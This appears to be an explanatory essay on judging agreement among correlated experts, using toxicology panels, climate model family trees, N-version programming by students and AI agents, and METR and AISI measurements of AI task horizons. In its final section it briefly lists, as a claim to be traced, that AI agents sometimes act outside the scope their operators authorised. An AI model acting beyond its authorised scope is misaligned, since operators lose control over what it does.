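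The score depends heavily on what goes on the lists. Adding ten textbook facts that every toxicologist accepts, such as that blood flows through the liver, would raise the score for toxicologists 1 and 9 from 0 to 10/17, or 0.59, which is almost as high as the original score for toxicologists 1 and 2. The lists should therefore contain only sources that could plausibly be wrong and whose failure would change the expert's verdict.

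A low score can also mislead. Two experts who share one source out of nine score only 0.11, but if that source is the factory's exposure records and both verdicts depend on it, an error in the records would make both experts wrong. The score is useful for deciding which pairs to question first, but whether to merge a pair should depend on what would happen to their verdicts if the shared source were wrong.

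### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

Anyone who counts lines of evidence assumes that two results from different sources support a claim better than two from the same source. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis, and it has exceptions.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, consider a scientist who doesn't know whether an instrument works. If it works, it always reports the truth. If it doesn't, it gives a positive result at random, with the same probability whatever the truth is. Let r be the probability that an instrument works and a the probability that a broken one gives a positive result. Two positive results from two separate instruments support the hypothesis better than two from one instrument only if:

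1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

Separate instruments are unlikely to go wrong together, which favours using two. But if a broken instrument rarely gives a positive result, a second positive from the same instrument is strong evidence that it works. This can outweigh the advantage of using two instruments when the scientist had little trust in the instrument to begin with. In this model, two instruments always give stronger support than one if each is at least 50% likely to work, so the exception concerns only instruments that the scientist had reason to doubt.

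Bovens and Hartmann also find that a second positive result can lower confidence in a hypothesis when the same dubious instrument, which would probably give positive results if broken, confirms a second weak prediction. An instrument that reports harm in everything soon looks broken, and listeners may reasonably conclude that an expert who warns about everything is unreliable too.

Claveau and Grenier object in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* to the assumption that a broken instrument errs at random each time. It's odd to suppose that two readings from the same broken instrument share its fault but not the direction of its error. Following Claveau (2013) in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, they treat a broken instrument as biased, so that it always gives the same result. A second positive from the same instrument then adds nothing.

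The table shows how confident an undecided listener is that the solvent is harmful after toxicologists get two positive results with cheap kits, under each of the two assumptions. The doubtful kits have a 10% chance of working, and a broken one has a 10% chance of reporting harm. For the better kits, the figures are 70% and 50%.

| Kits | Same kit twice, random errors | Same kit twice, constant bias | Two separate kits |
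|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 92% | 68% | 82% |
| Better | 91% | 85% | 97% |

Constant bias is the better model for most shared sources on an expert panel. If the factory measured exposure wrongly, the error shifts the estimates of everyone who uses the records in the same direction. This supports merging experts who share a source.

But Claveau and Grenier show that another kind of variety, in which reports concern separate predictions of the hypothesis rather than come from separate instruments, can fail to help even when the sources are probably reliable. Suppose a harmful solvent leaves a distinctive deposit in the liver half the time, and a harmless one never does. Each of two laboratories is 80% likely to be reliable, and an unreliable one reports the deposit half the time whether or not it is there. If both laboratories report the deposit, the odds that the solvent is harmful rise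 41-fold. If each reports a different sign, and the second sign is just as distinctive, the odds rise only 25-fold. Either sign would prove harm if it were really there, so the only doubt is whether the laboratories saw it correctly, and looking for the same sign twice is the best way to reduce that doubt.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". The rule is good enough to justify a panel counting its lines of evidence, but the exceptions are a reason not to treat the count as exact. A fourth line adds little if nobody trusts it, and rechecking the most important finding may be more useful.

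### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks that philosophers have concentrated too much on independence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen granules moving in water. He suspected that the unusual size and shape of this plant's pollen caused the motion, so he tried pollen from other plants, and it moved too. He then tried powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, to test whether the motion came from a vital force in living matter, and they also moved. Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. Almost 80 years after Brown's observations, Einstein explained the motion by the movement of the liquid's molecules, and the physicist Jean Perrin cited these experiments as evidence for that explanation.

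Brown's experiments were not independent, because they shared most of their equipment and procedure. A fault in the way he suspended the particles could have misled him every time. Each experiment was still valuable because it ruled out a rival explanation. On Schupbach's account, a new method helps when the favoured explanation predicts that it will give the same result and a remaining rival predicts that it won't, even if the two methods are otherwise almost identical.

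This improves the tracing procedure by showing which new source to look for. In the earlier example, a former factory worker suspected that a chemical used on the night shift had caused the workers' liver disease. A second cohort from a factory that uses the same chemical would have different people and different records but would leave her suspicion untested, whereas a cohort from a factory without the chemical would test it. Conversely, if the rat laboratory repeated its study with a new supply of feed, the overlap score between the two studies would be high, but the repetition would rule out contaminated feed. The table of experts should therefore have another column for the rival explanations that each source excludes.

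Schupbach thinks his account works for theoretical models as well as for experiments. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, disagrees about models that make incompatible assumptions about the world. Suppose two climate models represent clouds in conflicting ways and both predict strong warming. Harris argues that the favoured explanation of their agreement must be that the prediction is true and both models are suitable for making it, not merely lucky. But someone who thinks the treatment of clouds matters must hold that at most one model is suitable. If they think it doesn't matter, they expect the models to agree anyway, so the second model doesn't test a rival explanation.

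Harris compares the models to people whom a detective questions about a murder. In one room, exactly one person saw the crime and the others can only guess. As more of them separately name the same suspect, the witness is more likely to be among them, so the detective should become more confident. In another room, either everybody saw the murder or nobody did, and all have promised to give the same answer. After hearing one of them, the detective learns nothing from the rest. Harris argues that Schupbach's account doesn't explain why agreement in the first room is good evidence. An outsider has to judge which room the experts, or their models, resemble more.

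### The family trees of climate models

Climate scientists have tried to answer that question by tracing their models' ancestry. A climate model simulates the atmosphere, the oceans and often living things. Many groups build such models, and the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects their results in successive phases. Researchers have often given each model equal weight when averaging the projections, much as a minister might count each toxicologist once.

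A difference in nationality is weak evidence that two climate models are independent, because groups in different countries borrow one another's code. Norway's NorESM and Taiwan's TaiESM, for example, are both based on an American model from the National Center for Atmospheric Research.

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, drew a family tree of climate models from their output. They measured how temperature or rainfall varied over space and time in each simulation, and grouped the models that behaved most alike. Models from the same institution were close together on the tree, as were models that shared a version of the same atmospheric component, and successive versions of a single model. But similar output doesn't prove shared ancestry, since two models may resemble each other because both are accurate.

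A later study, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, looked at the models in CMIP's fifth phase. They agreed better with observations than older models, and the poorest models had disappeared. But most were closely tied to their predecessors, and some groups had exchanged ideas and code, so the new models were not independent of one another or of the previous generation. An outsider who hears that two generations of models agree should not treat the newer one as an entirely independent opinion.

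Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, built a family tree of climate models by tracing their code, so the tree didn't depend on how similar the models' results were. According to Eos, it covers 167 models, including 114 from CMIP's third, fifth and sixth phases. The researchers concentrated on atmospheric physics, especially clouds, which scientists think contributes most to the uncertainty about climate sensitivity, or how much the climate warms in response to carbon dioxide. They found 12 main families, and models in the same family often had similar climate properties.

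The family that includes the American model's descendants grew from 3 model configurations in the third phase to 17 in the fifth and 32 in the sixth, according to Kuma and colleagues' supplement.

This affects averages as well as head counts. Suppose eight models from one family project 4 degrees of warming, while two other families of two models each project 3 degrees. The average over the 12 models is about 3.7 degrees, but the average over the three families is about 3.3. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson found that weighting models by their code and by their family partly reconciled the differences in climate sensitivity between the fifth and sixth phases. So part of the apparent change between the two phases seems to have come from which families supplied the most models.

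The 12 families are only a rough count of independent climate models, because families exchange ideas and models within one family can differ in ways that matter. Giving each family equal weight also assumes that they are equally good, but one may have grown because other groups recognised that its code worked well. The basic finding that greenhouse gases warm the planet also rests on physics and observations, so the models' shared ancestry does not undermine it. The family trees matter most when somebody uses the number of agreeing models to support a particular estimate.

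### Where the tracing goes wrong

Climate scientists can inspect a model's code, but an expert's reasons are often harder to find. A toxicologist asked why she thinks a chemical is harmful may answer that her conclusion rests on thirty years of experience. She may also name the study she finds easiest to defend, even if she believed the chemical was harmful before that study appeared, so one should ask when she formed her view. She also cannot list assumptions she has never noticed, a difficulty that defenders of social diversity emphasise.

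The pattern of verdicts won't show where an untraced expert's opinion came from. Pilditch and colleagues note that three people may give the same report because they share evidence, because they conferred, or because they have similar backgrounds, and that these cases can look identical from outside. An outsider should therefore count the untraced experts in two ways, first as sharing their colleagues' evidence and then as having their own, and report the range. If toxicologists 3 and 8 could cite only their experience, the range would be three to five lines of evidence, with three if they had absorbed what their colleagues read and five if each had separate grounds.

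Pilditch and colleagues also argue that the Bayesian tools that work well for a few sources fail once people talk to one another in even a small social network. A table of sources represents evidence as passing only from studies to experts, so it can only be approximate in a field where experts have discussed the evidence with one another for years.

The opposite mistake is to merge too many opinions. All ten toxicologists trained in toxicology and use statistics, but if such general similarities counted as a common source, any panel could be reduced to one opinion. A reader can avoid this by naming a specific fault and asking whose verdict it would reverse. If the blood tests at the factory were faulty, toxicologists 1 and 3 would have to reconsider, but toxicologist 2, who used hospital diagnoses, might not.

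Experts who share data can also check whether a result depends on one analyst's choices. Silberzahn and Uhlmann's 29 teams reached different results from the same football records. When several analysts agree about a dataset, one person's choices are less likely to have produced the result, so a listener can be nearly as confident in their verdict as in the data.

Finally, a shared source seriously weakens the evidence only if it has a real chance of being wrong. Suppose three lines of evidence, each right 75% of the time, all depend on one further assumption, and all would point to harm if it were false. If the assumption is a textbook fact with a one in a thousand chance of being false, an undecided listener who hears that all three found harm can still be 96% confident that the harm is real. If it is an untested guess with a one in five chance of being false, the listener should be only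 72% confident. A critic who discovers that all the experts rely on the same assumption therefore still has to give a reason to doubt it.

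## Estimate how far the experts' errors move together

Tracing sources can miss errors that experts share for other reasons, and it shows only roughly how much a shared source matters. If the experts have answered similar questions before, and the true answers are now known, an outsider can measure how far their errors move together. An expert's error on a question is the estimate minus the true value. Two experts' errors have a correlation of 1 if they always rise and fall together in proportion, and 0 if they show no such tendency.

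### From a correlation to a number of experts

Suppose n toxicologists each estimate how many workers a solvent has made ill. Their estimates are neither too high nor too low on average. Each toxicologist's error has the same variance, σ², which is the average squared error, and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors then contains n terms of σ², one for each toxicologist, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each way of taking two of them in order. To average the estimates one divides the sum by n, which divides the variance by n²:

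variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

The average of m fully independent toxicologists would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

effective number of experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), Broomell and Budescu credit this result to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. The table applies it to panels of different sizes.

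| Experts on the panel | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Any number | No limit | Below 10 | Below 3.3 | Below 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts count as about 2.7 and forty as about 3.1. No number of experts can count as more than 3.3, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows. If each toxicologist is typically off by 10 workers, the average of ten would be off by about 3 if they were independent, but by about 6 at this correlation. Thirty more toxicologists would only reduce that to 5.6. (If some pairs are more alike than others, one can use the average correlation over all pairs, provided that the experts are about equally accurate.)

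Published figures are often correlations between experts' judgments, which are usually much higher than correlations between their errors. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell in a year. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies found correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine.

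Good experts' judgments correlate because the experts are responding to the same facts. Suppose the true number of ill workers varies between factories with a standard deviation twice that of the toxicologists' errors. The toxicologists' estimates would then correlate at 0.8 even if their errors were fully independent. Using 0.8 in the formula as the correlation between errors would count ten independent experts as 1.2.

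An ordinary correlation can also understate the experts' shared error, because it measures each error relative to that expert's own average error. If all ten toxicologists overestimate by 20 workers on average, the calculation subtracts the 20. Their errors might then show no correlation, yet averaging their estimates would leave the whole bias in place. One should therefore check the average error as well.

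### Whether to mix groups or sources

A panel that wants to reduce its error needs to know where the shared part comes from. Suppose each expert's error on a panel of ten has a variance of 1, of which 0.30 comes from a source that all ten use, 0.02 from assumptions common in the demographic group they all belong to, and 0.68 from each expert individually. Averaging divides the individual part by ten but leaves the other two unchanged, so the variance of the panel's average is 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.068, or 0.388.

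If half the members came from a second group whose errors were independent of the first group's, the group part would halve and the total would fall to 0.378. If half the members instead used a separate, equally good source with independent errors, the source part would halve and the total would fall to 0.238.

| Panel of ten | Source 0.30, group 0.02 | Source 0.02, group 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| One group, one source | 0.388 | 0.388 |
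| Two groups mixed equally, one source | 0.378 | 0.238 |
| One group, half the panel uses a separate source | 0.238 | 0.378 |

With the first set of figures, a separate source raises the effective number of experts from 2.6 to 4.2, and mixing the groups hardly changes it. Even if the two groups erred in exactly opposite directions, so that the group part vanished, the variance would fall only to 0.368. With the second set, mixing the groups is better by the same margin.

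A track record can help show which set of figures is closer to the truth. In the first case, the errors of two experts who share both group and source should correlate at 0.32, those of two who share only the source at 0.30, and those of two who share only the group at 0.02. An outsider can sort pairs of experts into these three categories and compare their average correlations. De Oliveira and Nisbett's surveys suggest that the correlation due to shared group is small for many everyday judgments, but they did not cover toxicologists estimating liver damage.

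### Why experts make the same mistakes

In Broomell and Budescu's model of how experts come to agree, each expert's judgment is a weighted average of the available cues, such as medical tests or past share prices, plus some random error. The correlation between two experts' judgments depends on how strongly the cues correlate with one another, how many cues there are, how unevenly each expert weights them, how similar the two experts' weights are, and how large the random errors are. The correlation between the cues usually matters most.

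In this model, experts who use different evidence can still be far from independent. If one toxicologist looks only at blood tests and another only at liver tissue, their judgments correlate as strongly as the two tests do, apart from random error. Blood and tissue results from the same rats will probably correlate strongly, so they belong to one line of evidence.

Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 self-proclaimed experts from fantasy baseball leagues, who judged the worth of unnamed players from four or five statistics. In the group whose statistics correlated at 0.74 on average, the participants' judgments correlated at 0.88 (the model had predicted 0.92). In the group whose statistics correlated at 0.27, the judgments correlated at 0.61 (the model had predicted 0.60). The test was small, with the 16 participants split into four groups, and the second group judged pitchers while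 the first judged batters.

They also calculate that, other things being equal, a panel usually gains more from an extra expert than from an extra cue. However, their measure of gain compares the panel with its typical member, so it does not count the benefit of a cue that makes every member more accurate. The result is therefore weaker evidence for choosing larger panels over new data than it seems.

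People who receive advice don't seem to allow for correlation in the evidence behind it. *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors* (Budescu and Yu, 2007) reports three studies that varied how strongly the cues behind the advice correlated. This didn't affect the recipients' confidence, which depended mostly on how predictable the event seemed, how far the advisers agreed, and how confident the advisers said they were.

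Experts can also share errors because some parts of a question are harder than others. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several people separately write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output. The method resembles an expert panel, and its reliability depends on the versions not failing together.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The instructors told them not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after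 it passed 200 tests, then ran every program on the same million inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, we would expect two or more programs to fail on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

The programmers made similar mistakes without copying each other. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Those who already had degrees had studied subjects including mathematics, astronomy, biology and management. Yet in the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities,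 and the most experienced programmer of real-time systems shared several faults with others.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of any problem may be harder than others. In that case, tracing each programmer's sources would not have revealed the dependence, because it came from the problem itself. Panels that answer hard questions may have the same weakness. Knight and Leveson tested only one application and note that their result may not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that some of them described it inaccurately.

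### Language models, and experts who consult them

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Agents from five companies wrote 69 programs to Knight and Leveson's specification, in three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed a 200-case acceptance test then ran on a million inputs each. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the results with the original ones.

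| Programs by | Inputs on which two or more should fail if independent | Inputs on which two or more failed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, in Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, in Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, in Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, in Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs also failed together far more often than independent programs would. When programs rarely fail, independent ones would almost never fail together, so a single shared fault can produce a huge ratio. The ratio of about 70 to 1 in two of the languages therefore doesn't mean that the agents' errors were seven times as correlated as the students'. The counts also pool all the programs in a language, so some of the joint failures may be between programs that the same company's agent wrote. Still, anyone who asks several companies' models the same question should not count their answers as separate opinions without evidence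 that their errors differ.

The same applies to human experts who consult these models. Suppose the errors of ten experts are independent, each with a variance of 1. Every expert then asks the same language model, whose error also has a variance of 1, and moves halfway towards its answer. Each expert becomes more accurate, with the variance of their error falling from 1 to 0.5. But all ten answers now share the model's error, so the variance of the panel's average rises from 0.10 to 0.275, about the same as averaging 3.6 of the original experts.

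Consulting models from different developers helps only if those models make different mistakes. If five of the experts use one developer's model and five use another's, the variance is 0.15 when the two models' errors are independent, but 0.25 when they correlate at 0.8. A panel should therefore record which models its members used and keep the answers they gave beforehand. (A model can still be useful as an extra opinion. If each expert moved only one eleventh of the way towards its answer, the panel would be as accurate as eleven independent experts.)

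### Why a low correlation is not enough

The effective number of experts describes how accurate their average is. It isn't enough to determine how much to trust a unanimous verdict, because different patterns of error can produce the same correlation between pairs of experts.

Suppose ten toxicologists are each right 70% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.3. In one field, all ten follow the same handbook on 30% of questions and judge separately on the rest. The handbook is also right 70% of the time. If all ten agree, they have very probably followed the handbook, and an undecided listener should be only 72% confident that they are right. In another field, each toxicologist decides separately whether to follow the handbook, and does so on about 55% of questions. The correlation between any two toxicologists is again 0.3, but if all ten agree, the listener should be 96% confident,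 because several of them have probably judged for themselves.

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén (2020), in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, tried to prove a general connection between independence and reliability. He calls experts autonomous to the extent that other experts' verdicts do not directly influence theirs, although colleagues may still persuade them with evidence and arguments. An expert may count her colleagues' opinions as evidence when deciding what to believe privately. But Dellsén thinks it valuable for her to set those opinions aside when she speaks as an expert, as a doctor does when she bases a second opinion on the patient's symptoms and test results and ignores the first doctor's diagnosis.

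He represents a lack of autonomy by a ratio:

dependence = probability that all the experts accept the claim ÷ product of their individual probabilities of accepting it

He then compares two groups that differ in dependence. He assumes that each member of one group is as likely to accept the claim as a matching member of the other, and that if the claim is true, both groups are equally likely to agree on it. By Bayes' rule:

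probability that the claim is true, given agreement = probability that it is true × probability of agreement if it is true ÷ probability of agreement overall

The first two quantities on the right are the same for both groups. The more dependent group is more likely to agree overall, so for that group the last quantity is larger and the result is smaller. Agreement within the more autonomous group is therefore the better sign of truth.

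The algebra is correct, but Wright objects in *The Value of Independence between Experts* to the assumption that both groups are equally likely to agree on truths. The more dependent group agrees more often, so if it doesn't agree more often on truths, it must agree more often on falsehoods. The assumption therefore contains the conclusion. Assuming instead that the groups are equally likely to agree on falsehoods would reverse the result. In the invented figures below, half of all claims are true.

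| Group | Agrees on this share of claims | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Probability that an agreed claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More autonomous | 25% | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Less autonomous, extra agreement all on falsehoods | 30% | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| Less autonomous, extra agreement all on truths | 30% | 50% | 10% | 83% |

Dellsén anticipated the worry that two real groups would seldom agree on truths equally often. He showed that a weaker condition is enough: the ratio of the groups' dependence must be greater than the ratio of their chances of agreeing on a truth. The last row fails this condition, since 30/25 is less than 50/40. But Wright replies that this condition also assumes, without justification, that the dependent group's extra agreement is mostly on falsehoods.

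The ratio is also a poor measure of influence. If half of all solvents are harmful, two toxicologists who have never met and are each right 70% of the time will both call a solvent harmful in 29% of cases. Each calls a solvent harmful 50% of the time, and multiplying those probabilities gives 25%, so they count as dependent although neither has influenced the other.

Wright values autonomy for a different reason, which he calls critical triangulation. Other things being equal, a group that examines a claim from more relevant viewpoints is less likely to accept it by mistake. If Iris accepts a claim only because Jill does, the group never uses what Iris knows, which may include an objection that Jill has missed. Autonomy therefore adds little when the experts all think alike, as Barnett's chicken-sexers do.

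So Wright also recommends choosing experts who would investigate the question in different ways. A panel on how a policy affects long-term unemployment would do better with a macroeconomist from the US Federal Reserve, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist than with three Federal Reserve macroeconomists. He notes that people sometimes take independence to mean a difference in values, location, university or discipline, and suggests that these differences matter for knowledge only insofar as they bring different perspectives. A demographic mix would then help to the extent that it brought relevant new ways of examining the question.

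Wright doesn't claim to prove that critical triangulation always works, and he accepts that other mechanisms may have the opposite effect. His conclusion is weaker than Dellsén's, because it says only that diverse groups are less likely to agree on something false. For example, a cautious group that agrees on 10 of 100 claims, 3 of them false, makes fewer mistakes than a group that agrees on 30, 5 of them false. But when the cautious group agrees, it is right only 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other group. Wright accepts that Dellsén's stronger conclusion requires the extra viewpoints to prevent more false agreement than true agreement. He expects this to happen if each expert's perspective tracks the truth better than average.

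*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed 40 expert panels that had answered questions whose true answers later became available. How much the experts agreed did not predict how well a panel performed. On panels whose members tended to err on the same side, the experts judged their own uncertainty worse, but the averages of their estimates had smaller percentage errors. Both relationships were weak.

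### Test questions with known answers

Cooke's panels used a method he developed for cases in which nobody can yet check the experts' main answers. Each expert also answers about ten or more test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each quantity, the expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and one that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. A well-calibrated expert's outer values should enclose the truth about nine times in ten.

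The method scores experts on how well their ranges fit the true answers and on how narrow those ranges are, since anyone can capture the true answers by giving very wide ranges. It gives more weight to the experts who score well, and none to those whose calibration falls below a threshold. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reports that the weighted combinations beat equal weighting in 45 of 62 studies when tested on questions that were not used to set the weights.

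Clemen had earlier found a much smaller advantage, in 9 of 14 studies, by leaving out one test question at a time and predicting it from the rest. Cooke answers that this procedure is biased against his method, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who got it wrong, and the combination then has to predict that question. His objection is sound, though he is defending his own method.

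More test questions make calibration scores more reliable. Cooke compares a perfectly calibrated expert with an overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the truth 60% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the better calibration score 24% of the time with five questions and 14% of the time with ten.

The same answers show how much the experts depend on one another. The measure is where the true value fell within each expert's stated range on each question. If it often falls near the top of two experts' ranges on the same questions, they are underestimating together. Across the 40 panels, with 698 experts in total, the average correlation between experts on this measure was 0.39. If the errors themselves were that strongly correlated, ten experts would provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

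Cooke also found that experts' percentage errors had a fat tail, meaning that enormous errors kept appearing and the average never settled down. For such errors, the variance on which the effective number depends may have no stable value, so the formula doesn't suit every kind of quantity. In an earlier set of 49 studies, simple averages of the experts' middle values were off by about 1,472 times the true value on average. Combining the experts' whole ranges with equal weights and taking the middle of the result reduced this to 3.8 times, and weighting by performance reduced it to 2.2. When estimates may differ by factors of thousands, combining ranges is therefore better than averaging single figures.

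### Giving a range for the correlation

A few test questions can score an expert, but they give a poor estimate of how strongly two experts' errors correlate. If the correlation is 0.3 on ten questions, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Averaging over all the pairs on a panel helps less than one might hope, because every pair answered the same ten questions. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* suggests such estimation error as one reason why simple methods, which assume equal skill or independence, often do well when past data are scarce. With more data, modelling the correlations can improve forecasts. *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) used 85 people's answers to 180 questions. Its model, which allowed for correlation, gave better forecasts than models that assumed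 independence, and those models were overconfident.

With a short record, it is therefore reasonable to weight experts equally when averaging their estimates, but the stated uncertainty should still allow for correlation between their errors. The listener should choose a low and a high value for this correlation, ρ, and see whether the conclusion changes.

Tracing the experts' sources can give the low value. In the earlier example, five of the ten toxicologists used the factory records, three the rat studies and two the chemical argument, so 14 of the 45 possible pairs shared a source. With the accuracy figures assumed there, the errors of such a pair correlate at about 0.57. If the other pairs were fully independent, the average correlation would be about 0.18. The true figure is probably higher, because the toxicologists may also share assumptions or find the same cases difficult. The high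 value can come from similar panels that have answered test questions. If there are none, several people can each estimate the correlation and average their estimates. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* reports that averaging makes estimates of a correlation more accurate, and that adding people usually helps much more than having one person use several methods.

Suppose the ministry settles on a correlation between 0.2 and 0.5, so that its ten toxicologists count as between 3.6 and 1.8 independent ones. Their average estimate is that the solvent has made 100 workers ill, and each is typically off by 20. The ministry will pay compensation if there are more than 85 cases. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the ministry has no other information, ten independent toxicologists would make it 99% confident that there are more than 85. With the correlation it has estimated, its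 confidence should be between 84% and 92%. If the threshold were 50 cases, its confidence would be above 99.9% at either end of the range, and it would not need to know the correlation more precisely.

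## Trace the evidence behind claims about AI risk

Nobody can score experts on AI catastrophes by their track record, because no such catastrophe has happened. An outsider who wants to know what agreement about AI risk is worth has to rely mostly on tracing the experts' sources. "AI is dangerous" is too vague for this, since evidence that AI systems are improving quickly may not show that anyone will lose control of them. It helps to split the slogan into three claims:

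- The length of task that AI can complete doubles about every four months.
- AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, sometimes act outside the scope their operators authorised.
- Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover.

### Where the four-month figure comes from

Between April and June 2026, three organisations published almost the same doubling time. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave 4.2 months for software tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who forecast AI progress, gave 4 and 4.5 months in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*.

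All three figures come from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives a model many tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The length at which that chance is 50% is the model's 50% time horizon, and METR finds the 80% horizon in the same way. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours, and the model may finish them much sooner.

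AISI explains in a footnote that it calculated the 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* credited the figure to METR, so someone who read both might count one calculation as two findings. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their earlier estimate of 5.5 months partly because METR had published new measurements. Anthropic's footnote also refers to METR. METR, in turn, published Thomas Kwa's forecast of when AI will automate AI development, which Kwa based on the AI Futures Project's model, and that model used METR's horizons.

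METR (2026) released the new measurements, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The table compares the growth METR found over different periods with the later estimates.

| Estimate | Whose test results | Doubling time | Growth in task length per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | METR | 6.5 months | 3.6-fold |
| METR, models since 2023 | METR | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
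| METR, models since 2024 | METR | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| Lifland | METR | 4.5 months | 6.3-fold |
| AISI, software tasks | METR | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| Kokotajlo | METR | 4 months | 8-fold |
| AISI, hacking tasks | AISI | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |

The later estimates based on METR's results are closer to one another than METR's own figures for different periods are. Their closeness is weak evidence for the four-month figure, because a different choice of models or dates could have produced three months or six.

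An error at METR would affect every claim that relies on its measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026. Anyone who had used the earlier values had to revise them. Other errors are possible, because METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

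If the long tasks take people only half as long as METR thinks, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 6 hours rather than 12. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a horizon of about 5 minutes. Going from there to 12 hours by February 2026 took 7.2 doublings in 21 months, or one every 2.9 months. Reaching 6 hours would have taken 6.2 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. Such an error would change the estimates but cast little doubt on rapid growth.

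*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) identifies a different problem in METR's results. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour, so some of the growth between them may come from the measuring scale rather than from better models.

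### Whether other tests confirm it

AISI's hacking tests are the best candidate for a second line of evidence. AISI used its own tasks and timed experts on over a third of them. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But in November 2025 AISI had estimated 8 months, and two models released after February were far above the new trend. Only six of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more. One of the two models, Claude Mythos Preview, solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process.

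The two organisations share some methods. Both measure difficulty by human time, so if the flat stretch that Fithian found also exists for hacking tasks, it would distort both trends. METR also began using Inspect, AISI's testing software, in January. But when METR ran three models on the new tasks with both Inspect and its old software, the horizons barely differed (119 and 116 minutes for OpenAI's o3), so a fault in Inspect probably doesn't explain the agreement. AISI and METR also test many of the same models, but their measurements can still be independent, as when toxicologists study the same solvent.

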